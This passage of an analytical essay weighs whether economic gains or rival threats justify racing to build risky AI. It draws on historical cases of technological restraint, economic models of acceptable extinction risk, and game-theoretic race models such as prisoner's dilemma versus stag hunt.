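Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, surveyed about 160 candidate cases, though he warned that many needed "much further analysis". *Paths Untaken* (2022) includes delays that nobody chose. For example, English inventors did not pursue mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Other cases are closer to restraint. Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built, and a Soviet committee stopped work on an early version of the internet.

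The usual causes of delay or abandonment in Maas's survey are cost, doubts about feasibility, bureaucratic infighting and diplomacy. He finds genuine concern about risks, treaties or public opinion in only "a few cases". Some of his explanations are doubtful. He says electric cars lost to petrol ones in the early 1900s because buyers thought petrol engines were more masculine, but weak batteries seem a more likely reason.

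### Geoengineering, nuclear power and challenge trials

Heninger's first case is geoengineering, which here means releasing fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates its direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and its worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. No country has tried it. Until 2006, a taboo kept scientists to one or two papers a year on it. The chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo that year, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 a year.

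Outdoor experiments have been harder to start. Scientists proposed two in the stratosphere between 2010 and 2023, and neither took place. In 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, unanimously rejected another outdoor geoengineering experiment, according to Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024). Opponents say nobody has shown the technology to be safe, but their opposition also prevents tests that might do so.

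AI Impacts estimates that a large country acting alone would gain about $10 billion a year, which is 0.1% to 1% of the worldwide benefit. A government might well give up that gain to avoid being blamed for droughts in neighbouring countries.

Nuclear power appealed to every rich country, but they made different choices about it. France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. Italy closed all of its reactors by 1990, after the Chernobyl disaster and a referendum, and in 2011, 94% of voters rejected a plan to build new ones. AI Impacts' study of nuclear power estimates what America has forgone by assuming that reactors replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, at a saving of $20 per megawatt-hour. For 800 million of the country's 4 billion megawatt-hours, that would save $16 billion a year. Cleaner air would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. For Germany, the study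 cites an estimate that closing half the reactors cost $3.4 billion a year, including climate damage, and caused 1,100 deaths a year. The estimated benefit from avoiding waste and accidents was $0.2 billion.

The American estimate assumes that reactors would be much cheaper under different rules. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, which AI Impacts attributes to increasingly strict regulation. Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse* also says that cost, more than safety or waste, is the fundamental reason construction stalled. Whether Americans gave up something valuable depends on whether the rules caused the expense. If the technology is inherently expensive, utilities merely turned down a bad investment. Some of the restraint may be ending, as several countries, including Italy, have announced plans to expand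 nuclear power, and technology companies want reactors to power AI.

In a human challenge trial, doctors give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them to learn within about two months whether it works. AI Impacts' *vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that such trials could have produced Covid vaccines two months sooner, saving the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000–110,000 lives, although another method in the same study gives only 20,000 lives. About 38,000 people wanted to volunteer, and a manufacturer with a two-month head start could probably have made billions. But nobody ran a Covid challenge trial until after regulators had approved several vaccines.

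AI Impacts traces the delay to the ethics boards that review medical research. A board gets blamed if a study it approved goes wrong, but gets little credit if the study succeeds.

The estimate of two months looks optimistic. It assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, but according to the same study, preparation takes at least eight months. They would have had to start by November 2019, before anyone had identified the virus. Challenge trials are also not a dangerous technology in the sense used here, because the people at risk would have been volunteers. Still, the case shows that an ethical rule can survive a large, immediate economic incentive to break it, even in an emergency.

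Rick Korzekwa, who drew lessons from all three cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, describes a more general weakness. He could not tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, because a government or company is tempted only by the value it expects to capture, and it was unclear who could have captured the value.

### The American supersonic airliner

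Supporters of an American supersonic airliner used the necessity argument for eight years, until Congress rejected it.

Britain and France announced a supersonic airliner, Concorde, in November 1962. Najeeb Halaby, the head of the Federal Aviation Agency, told President John F. Kennedy that if it succeeded, America would lose its leadership in civil aviation and more than 50,000 jobs. He added that a president might one day have to fly in a foreign aircraft (Horwitch, 1982, *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program*). According to *Advice and Dissent* (2019), supporters in industry and government also saw supersonic flight as the "next inevitable advance in commercial aviation". On 4 June 1963 Pan American ordered six Concordes, and the next day Kennedy announced an American supersonic programme.

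Halaby had repeatedly turned down European offers to build an airliner together, which Horwitch thinks helped push Britain and France to build Concorde together. Estimates of the threat from Concorde depended on who made them. In March 1965 the director of the CIA advised a cabinet-level committee to be very skeptical of the Anglo-French forecasts. That autumn the aviation agency, which wanted more urgency, told the same committee that it "must assume" Concorde would succeed. Early in 1966 the economist Stephen Enke, who advised the committee's chairman, went to Paris and London to explore whether both sides could slow their programs proportionally. He found the British resigned to losing money on Concorde.

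In September 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the supersonic transport "is going to be built". He said the question was whether people would fly in American supersonic planes or in those of other nations (text at The American Presidency Project). Supporters predicted that without an American model the trade balance would worsen by about $16 billion, according to American Heritage's *Here Comes Superplane*.

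By then the project was in trouble. Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast* reports that the estimated weight of Boeing's design rose from 500,000 to 675,000 pounds in a year, and that the government's share of the cost grew from 75% to 90%. Officials had already ruled out supersonic flights over American land because of sonic booms. Environmental studies suggested that a large fleet could damage the ozone layer.

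The House of Representatives voted against further funding for the American supersonic transport on 18 March 1971. Volpe warned that "our economy will suffer great losses" if the Senate did the same (*Statement by Secretary of Transportation John A. Volpe*, 1971). Six days later the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring the money (Voteview, *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23*). Boeing immediately laid off 7,500 workers, according to HistoryLink.

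The rivals went ahead, as supporters had predicted, and gained very little. Concorde began carrying passengers in January 1976, but only the British and French national airlines bought it, and they retired it in 2003. The Soviet Tu-144 did worse. Invention & Technology's *The Other Ssts* reports that one broke up at the 1973 Paris Air Show, killing 14 people. The Soviet Union began passenger service in 1977 and ended it soon after a fatal fire the following year. European manufacturers eventually became serious competitors to Boeing through Airbus, with ordinary subsonic airliners.

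The supporters therefore correctly predicted that others would build the aircraft but overestimated its value. Because it turned out to be worth so little, the case is not evidence that people give up valuable technologies. But it shows that three presidents and their advisers could badly overestimate the harm of coming second, partly on the advice of an agency that wanted to run the programme. The programme was also easy to stop, because taxpayers were paying for nearly all of it and Congress could withhold the money.

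### Editing genes that children inherit

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA, and the resulting child can pass the change on to later generations. A mistake could therefore harm people who never agreed to the risk. At an international summit in December 2015, the organisers said it would be irresponsible to start such pregnancies until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed. Most governments with a policy were stricter. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020) found that 75 of 96 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though five of the 75 allowed exceptions.

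In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. His experiment shows that one scientist can break a norm that nearly all his colleagues accept, but it did not lead many others to do the same.

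Investors have since become interested. In 2025 the American company Preventive announced that it had raised $30 million to research whether embryo editing could be made safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that its backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. The same year, three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium.

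Parents have lost little so far from the restraint on editing embryos, because most couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose one without the disease. The restraint will be harder to maintain if companies can use editing to do what testing cannot, such as greatly lower the risk of several common diseases at once.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins and DNA from the same forms, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (Adamala and colleagues, December 2024), an article by 38 scientists in *Science*, warned that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not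 attack it. The bacterium could then spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The article argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and it urged funders not to support the work.

The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her own project to build a mirror cell. Researchers met in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September to discuss how to prevent mirror life without stopping useful chemistry. The boundary is difficult to set because a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could help to make long-lasting drugs but would also be a step towards a mirror cell.

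Adamala and her colleagues had research careers at stake, but no company was selling a product and no country relied on one. Chemists can also make many mirror molecules without mirror cells. The case is therefore weak evidence that people can resist an economically valuable technology, but it does show that scientists can recognise a danger and organise against it before much money is involved.

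### Britain gives up its slave trade

In 1807 Britain abolished its slave trade. This is a much harder test of whether a country will give up a profitable business to rivals than the technology cases, though it did not involve a technology. Opponents argued that foreign traders would carry the captives instead, so Britain would lose the income without helping Africans.

*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost about 1.8% of its national income a year for sixty years, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it. The same share of American national income today would be roughly half a trillion dollars a year. Kaufmann and Pape credit the campaign to religious reformers, who thought the trade was corrupting their own country and whose votes mattered to governments with small majorities. Some historians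 have doubted that the sacrifice was real. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the slave economy of the British Caribbean was already declining, but Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that it was still thriving when Parliament acted.

The opponents' prediction was partly right. About a quarter of the Africans whom traders shipped across the Atlantic were taken after 1807, most of them to Brazil and Cuba. Britain paid Spain and Portugal to sign treaties against the trade, and the Royal Navy seized slave ships, even in Brazilian ports in 1850. The Atlantic trade ended in the 1860s. Britain had stopped without waiting for its rivals, then spent decades forcing them to stop, which it could do only because it had the world's strongest navy.

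### How much the record proves

The people who compiled both collections were looking for examples of restraint, so the collections cannot show how common it is. A list of 160 abandoned technologies would be strong evidence that restraint is common if people had wanted to develop only 200, but not if they had wanted to develop 20,000. Maas replies that the record may also omit cases, because historians remember the weapons that armies built and forget those that were only planned. He is probably right, although few people may have badly wanted the technologies that were forgotten.

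The claim that economic value forces development should be tested against the value people expected at the time, even if many of these technologies were weak investments, as the supersonic airliner was. American officials expected the airliner to be very valuable in 1963, but by 1971 many in Congress did not, so it is only moderate evidence against the claim. The slave trade and challenge trials are stronger evidence, because the people who gave them up knew roughly what they were losing.

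Other cases may only be delays. Governments may yet turn to geoengineering if warming becomes bad enough, and nuclear reactors are already regaining support. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a permanent ban, but much less of a problem for someone who wants ten more years to make a technology safe.

This history is weaker evidence against the security argument for necessity than against the economic one. None of the seven technologies examined in detail would have let a rival conquer the country that held back. Halaby warned that America might come to depend on foreigners for supersonic military aircraft, but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, insisted that the airliner had no military justification. Maas's survey does include weapons, among them most of the 31–38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. But some of the countries that gave up a weapon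 had a better one, or an ally that did, and the Soviet Union secretly kept developing biological weapons after promising to stop.

### Conditions that recur, and AI

Several conditions made restraint easier, and AI shares them only in part.

| Condition | Where it helped | AI by comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whoever could go ahead would keep little of the value | Geoengineering, nuclear power | Companies expect to keep much of it |
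| Somebody who would not share in the gains could say no | Challenge trials, nuclear power, genome editing | Developers mostly decide for themselves |
| A small group of scientists set a norm early | Geoengineering, mirror bacteria | The field is large, and many careers depend on it |
| People had a tolerable substitute | Nuclear power, genome editing, the airliner | Narrower AI tools could supply some of the benefits |
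| The work was hard to hide | Nuclear power | Data centres are visible, but what they are training is not |

Maas observes that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build and had no profitable uses along the way. An unfinished airliner or mirror bacterium brings in no revenue, but AI companies sell each new model while they work on the next. Regulators who kept people from building reactors also kept engineers from learning how to build them cheaply. Korzekwa doubts that limits on the use of AI would hold back its development as much, since developers may be able to make dangerous systems more capable without releasing them.

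He is more hopeful about social norms. A chief executive who built a reactor without permission would be disgraced as well as fined, and he thinks the world would be much safer if people felt the same way about building AI against regulations. Accidents have often helped create such norms, though not always the ones experts wanted. After Chernobyl, much of the public wanted no new reactors at all, rather than safer ones.

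Even a norm as strong as the one against unlicensed reactors might not be enough for AI. The danger from reactors is roughly proportional to their number, so a country that builds half as many is safer even if its neighbours build more. He Jiankui's breach of the norm on genome editing directly affected only a few children. But if a single AI system could endanger everyone, as a single mirror bacterium might, restraint could fail with one breach.

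## How much danger an economic gain can outweigh

People have sometimes given up technologies worth billions a year, but that doesn't show they were right to. To judge whether the economic gains alone justify the danger, leaving aside competition with rivals, we need to know how much risk of death is worth accepting for a given increase in wealth. Economists estimate this from people's choices, such as how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job.

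### Jones on growth and survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, starts from an American estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. He then imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and asks how long people should run it.

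How much danger an economic gain can outweigh depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a curvature parameter, γ. When someone becomes ten times richer, an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to them if γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), a hundredth as much if γ is 2, and a thousandth as much if γ is 3.

As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and survival matters relatively more, so at some point they should stop running the AI. In Jones's model, that point comes when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, the ratio of the 10% yearly growth to the 1% yearly risk of extinction. With γ at 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and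 have taken a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start, even with γ at 1.

### A simplified example

The following example is much simpler than Jones's model but uses the same ingredients. Suppose a technology would immediately and permanently make everyone ten times richer, with a one-off risk *r* of killing everyone. If people refuse it, they consume what they do today for the rest of their lives. Call today's consumption 1, and count death as 0. The value of a year of life at consumption *c* is

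*u*(*c*) = *k* + ln *c*, if γ = 1

*u*(*c*) = *k* + *c*^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), if γ is above 1

where the constant *k* is set so that a year at today's level is worth six years' consumption, or *u*(1) = 6. Accepting the technology is better if (1 − *r*) × *u*(10) is greater than *u*(1), so the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/*u*(10).

| γ | *k* | *u*(10) | Largest acceptable risk | The same if people became infinitely rich |
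| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 6 + 2.303 = 8.303 | 28% | anything short of 100% |
| 2 | 7 | 7 − 0.1 = 6.9 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6.5 − 0.005 = 6.495 | 8% | 8% |

When γ is 2 or 3, people who become ten times richer already have nearly everything that money can add to their lives. The trillions of dollars that investors expect from AI are therefore a much weaker reason to accept danger than their size suggests. Jones thinks γ is probably above 1, partly because a value of 1 or less implies that people should accept almost certain extinction for a small chance of infinite wealth.

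The 8% figure comes from an example that favors the technology by assuming that people who refuse it will never get any richer. At an ordinary growth rate of 2% a year, they would be ten times richer in about 115 years anyway. When Jones allows for ordinary growth, the largest one-off risk worth taking for 10% growth is 4.9% with γ at 2, and 1.9% with γ at 3.

If the AI also halved the death rate, and so lengthened lives, Jones's limits would rise from 4.9% to 29% and from 1.9% to 26.5%. They rise this much because a second house adds less to a life than the first, while in his model a second century of life is worth as much as the first, apart from the discount for coming later. The strongest economic case for a dangerous technology is therefore that it would cure diseases. The higher limits don't apply to a developer who expects mainly profits and cheaper goods.

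### Now or never, and now or later

The example also assumes that people must take the technology now or never have it. Suppose they can instead wait two years. For someone with 40 years left to live, γ at 2, and a danger of 10%, accepting now is worth 0.9 × 40 × 6.9, or 248.4. Waiting gives them two years at today's level, then 38 richer years if all goes well. This is worth 2 × 6 + (1 − *r*) × 38 × 6.9, where *r* is the danger after the wait. The two choices are equal when *r* is about 9.8%.

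So someone who would accept a 13% risk to get the technology at all should accept only about 0.2 percentage points of extra risk to get it two years sooner, and the second figure is the relevant one for deciding how fast to develop it.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue that waiting may also let people learn whether a technology is dangerous before they depend on it. In their model, a new technology grows faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster comes, some industries that have adopted the new technology cannot return to the old one. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so it is best to start with the industries where the damage would be smallest and add the others as confidence grows.

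In their numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. Half of the industries using the technology could not give it up, and the damage would be one to five times what they produce. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%.

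In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly because it also does more damage, and the damage grows along with it. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses, and faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually.

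Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or barring it from the industries where it is most dangerous until the risk has fallen. Such rules can also discourage innovation. Gans (2024), another study of how fast to adopt AI, cites research finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law.

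The model fits some dangers better than others. It assumes that people learn about a technology's risks at the same rate however few industries use it, but Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that some faults may appear only in use. The model also concerns the adoption of a technology, not its development. If an AI system could cause harm while still in the laboratory, keeping it out of schools and power stations would not help, and people would have to slow its development.

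### People who die waiting

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a single household that never dies receives all the income, so a delay only postpones the benefits. But real people die while they wait, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, treats these deaths as the main harm of delay. He points out that 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might be able to cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

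He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *r*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk *r* below 97%.

This limit depends heavily on how people value the distant future. If they discount future years at 3% a year, one of the rates Bostrom uses, it falls from 97% to about 44%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33% even without discounting.

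Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Another year's wait is worthwhile, roughly, if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than the share of people who die that year multiplied by the chance that a launch would succeed. His formula for the simplest version, without discounting, gives these waits in years:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% of itself a year | By 10% | By 50% | By 90% |
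| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

The longest waits are justified when research moves at a moderate speed. If it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths, and if it is very fast, the research is soon finished and a long wait is unnecessary.

These waits are probably too short. Bostrom assumes everyone has the same one-in-40 risk of dying each year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or one person in 130. If the danger is 20%, another year of waiting is worthwhile in his model only if it cuts the danger by about two percentage points. At the actual death rate, a cut of about half a point would be enough. The difference disappears over several decades, as today's young people grow old, but most proposed delays are much shorter.

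### Whether waiting makes the technology safer

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In many of the cases he considers, it is therefore best to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. A developer who quotes him in favour of speed should also promise to pause. The plan assumes that the system is safe enough to study and that its owner will keep the promise.

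He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, computing power might accumulate during it and make progress more abrupt afterwards, or a short pause might become a permanent ban. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also treats the value of a pause as conditional: it rises with how fast safety knowledge grows during the pause and falls with the danger people face while they wait. If researchers learn nothing, a pause mostly postpones the danger.

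Small changes to a model can alter its recommendation. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) added pauses to Jones's model. Houlden later corrected a coding error that had hidden cases where some pause was best. Nobody has measured how much safer a year of research would make superintelligence, so the claim that waiting is useless needs as much evidence as the claim that it would help.

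### Whether future people count

Bostrom notes that his calculation covers only people alive now and leaves future generations for other work. Suppose we include them, and that humanity could last a million years if it avoids early extinction. A ten-year delay then gives up at most a hundred-thousandth of that future, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2003. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to giving extinction so much more weight than other risks.

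Counting future people doesn't always favour caution. In Jones's model, if AI brings infinite wealth but not longer lives, the acceptable risk shrinks towards zero as the future is given more weight. But if AI also halves the death rate while births continue as before, far more people will be alive in future, and in the model even a 90% risk could be worth taking when the future is discounted very little. This result again assumes that the choice is between now and never. If waiting a few decades would bring the same longer lives at much less risk, future generations would be better off with the delay.

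In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that living people want things a count of life-years leaves out, such as for the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, but replied that governments put far more weight on living citizens than on the distant future. Both can be right, because someone may care mostly about living people and still think extinction is worse than eight billion separate deaths. Bostrom's model counts only the deaths. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher risks.

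### Who bears the risk and who gains

The risk people would accept varies widely with how much they consume. In the simplified example with γ at 2, someone with half the average consumption would accept a 26% risk to become ten times richer, while someone with twice the average would accept only 6%. If the gains went elsewhere, as Borretti expects, the poorer person would accept no risk.

Age matters even more when the gain is a longer life. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying within a year, so for them almost any improvement in safety is worth a year's wait. Someone with a 10% chance of dying that year may reasonably want to go ahead. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy that prioritizes the worst off should therefore be quicker. But Haggstrom, writing at 58 in *Full speed ahead*, worries about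 being killed by AI before he is 65 and finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

A surgeon operates only on a patient who has agreed, but a developer of superintelligence would put everyone at risk, whether or not they had agreed. Even if 13% were the right limit for the average person choosing for himself, a company would still need some authority to make that choice for him.

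### What "we cannot afford to stop" supports

A large enough gain is a good reason to develop a dangerous technology eventually. It is a good reason to proceed at full speed only if waiting would do little to make the technology safer, or if so many people would die or suffer during the delay that the extra safety is not worth it. The second condition is plausible for a technology that would soon cure ageing, especially if we give little weight to future generations. It is much less plausible for one that would mainly make people richer, because they would still get most of that wealth after a few years' delay.

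A developer who cites economic gains as a reason not to delay should say how much danger another year of work would remove, how many people would miss the benefits in that time, and how those benefits would reach the people exposed to the danger. Without that information, only the threat from a rival could justify going ahead without the delay.

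## What kind of game the rivals are playing

A rival's threat makes racing necessary only if racing is our best choice whatever the rival does. That is true in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the stag hunt, where holding back is better if the rival also holds back. People who say "we must race" usually assume a prisoner's dilemma without stating the payoffs that would produce it. Several researchers have written such payoffs down, and fairly small changes in them turn one game into the other.

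### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much later work extends. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and μ, and chooses how much safety to apply, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

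Armstrong and his colleagues set the value of a working AI at 1 for the winner, a disaster at 0 for everyone, and a rival's success at 1 − *e* for the losers, where *e* is enmity. Enmity is 0 for teams that don't mind who wins and 1 for teams that think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. It can therefore be low because the rivals like each other, or because the disaster is so terrible that losing seems mild by comparison.

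Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety *s* by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by 1/μ points. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, because it matters who wins only if the AI works. But the team had a chance of 1/*n* of winning anyway, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case it has added a point of risk for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

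*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

and if this comes to more than 1, teams choose complete safety. The table shows the chance of disaster that the formulas give when μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually add danger, because a team that would probably lose anyway has little to lose by cutting corners. The exception is when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than haste. Then mainly the unskilled teams take risks, and the more rivals an unskilled team has, the less likely it is to win. With μ at 10, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%.

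The effect of information surprised the researchers more. A leading team that learns a rival is close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead, so in this example two teams that know each other's skill are in more danger than two that know nothing. Halving the enmity between the informed teams lowers their risk from 42% to 23%.

In this model the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. A quantity they call decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves a team's chance of winning. With a decisiveness of 5, a lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning, and with a decisiveness of 50 it gives 99%. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners then improves a team's chances more.

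Luck also changes how information affects safety. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or drop their precautions if they find they are close. In one simulation, this knowledge made the race safer when decisiveness was below 6 and more dangerous when it was above 6.

The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the harm that secrecy can do. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but he never showed that he had them. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and America hurried to catch up. By 1961 America had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. With the satellite Sputnik, disclosure sped up the race instead. It showed Americans that the Soviet Union was ahead, but only slightly, and President Eisenhower, who had not given speed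 much priority, began to hurry. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence for it. Nobody can measure decisiveness while a race is going on, either.

In both models, every team is already racing. The models help explain how dangerous a race will be, but a government deciding whether to race needs a model in which it can choose not to.

### An example with numbers

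Two equal rivals each choose whether to race or hold back. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both. Each side that races has a 15% risk of causing a catastrophe, independently of the other, while a side that holds back adds no risk. If there is no catastrophe, a side that races alone wins, and if both race or both hold back, each wins half the time. Side A can then expect the following payoffs.

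| | Formula | *C* = 1 | *C* = 2.6 | *C* = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A races alone | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| A holds back alone | −0.15*C* | −0.15 | −0.39 | −0.60 |
| Both race | 0.36 − 0.28*C* | 0.08 | −0.36 | −0.75 |

When both race, the chance that neither causes a catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, and A wins in half of those cases.

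When *C* is 1, A does better by racing whether B holds back (0.70 against 0.50) or races (0.08 against −0.15). Racing is therefore dominant, but both sides would prefer the 0.50 they get if both hold back to the 0.08 they get if both race, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is 2.6, A prefers to hold back if B does and to race if B races, so the game is a stag hunt. When *C* is 4, A should hold back even if B is racing, because the danger added by a second racer outweighs its chance of winning.

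The game changes at the values of *C* where racing and holding back give A the same payoff. If B holds back, this happens when 0.85 − 0.15*C* = 0.5, or *C* is about 2.33. If B races, it happens when *C* is about 2.83. So racing is dominant below 2.33, the game is a stag hunt between 2.33 and 2.83, and holding back is dominant above 2.83.

*C* measures how much worse a catastrophe is than losing, relative to how much better winning is than losing. A government that thought foreign domination nearly as bad as extinction would put *C* close to 0 and would race, while one that expected its people to survive defeat and recover would put *C* far above 3.

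The size of the winner's advantage matters as much. If losing is worth 0.5, because the loser can buy or copy much of what the winner builds, the thresholds fall to about 0.67 and 0.92. Both sides would then hold back even if a catastrophe were only as bad as winning is good. So if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right to doubt that a winner could dominate anyone, the game may not be a prisoner's dilemma. A lower risk raises the thresholds. If each racer carries a risk of 5% and losing is again worth 0, racing is dominant until *C* reaches 9.

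The upper threshold depends on the assumption that each racer adds its own risk. Suppose instead that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, so the risk is 15% whether one side races or both do. Joining a race then adds no danger, so a side should always race if its rival does. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma when the catastrophe's severity is below 2.33, but it is a stag hunt at any severity above that.

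Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, make a similar assumption. In their model, a catastrophic cost *c* falls on both countries as soon as either of them hurries. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

where *A* is the value of coming first, *B* is the value of coming second, and *x* is the chance that a careful country still beats a hasty one. Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 20%. The left side is then 0.3 × 6, or 1.8. If the cost is 1, both countries hurry. If it is 3, they can settle on either course, and both are better off being careful. So despite the report's title, its formula allows both games. Katzke and Futerman reached the trust dilemma by arguing, in effect, that anyone who believes in a huge *A* should also believe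 in a huge *c*. A later RAND paper, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise concludes that adding cumulative existential risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, turns the calculation into a test readers can apply to their own beliefs. It assigns 0 to a world where nobody builds superintelligence, and assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. The post notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement should be possible.

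The post also describes what game theorists call deadlock, a case that supporters of restraint tend to overlook. If losing is less bad than winning is good and the risk is low, both sides may prefer racing over mutual restraint. Neither would then want a treaty, even a perfectly enforced one. Deadlock cannot arise in the worked example, because the example assumes that sides that hold back still get the technology later. Someone who fears that a pause would become permanent would reject that assumption.

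### A leader and a laggard

Equal rivals are a special case. Roussel and colleagues let one side start ahead. Their model has four variables. The first is the leader's head start. The second is the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0, when losing is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything. The third is the cost of losing control of superintelligence, *C*, on the same scale as before. The fourth is uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In their formulas, this uncertainty acts as luck, which is the reverse of decisiveness.

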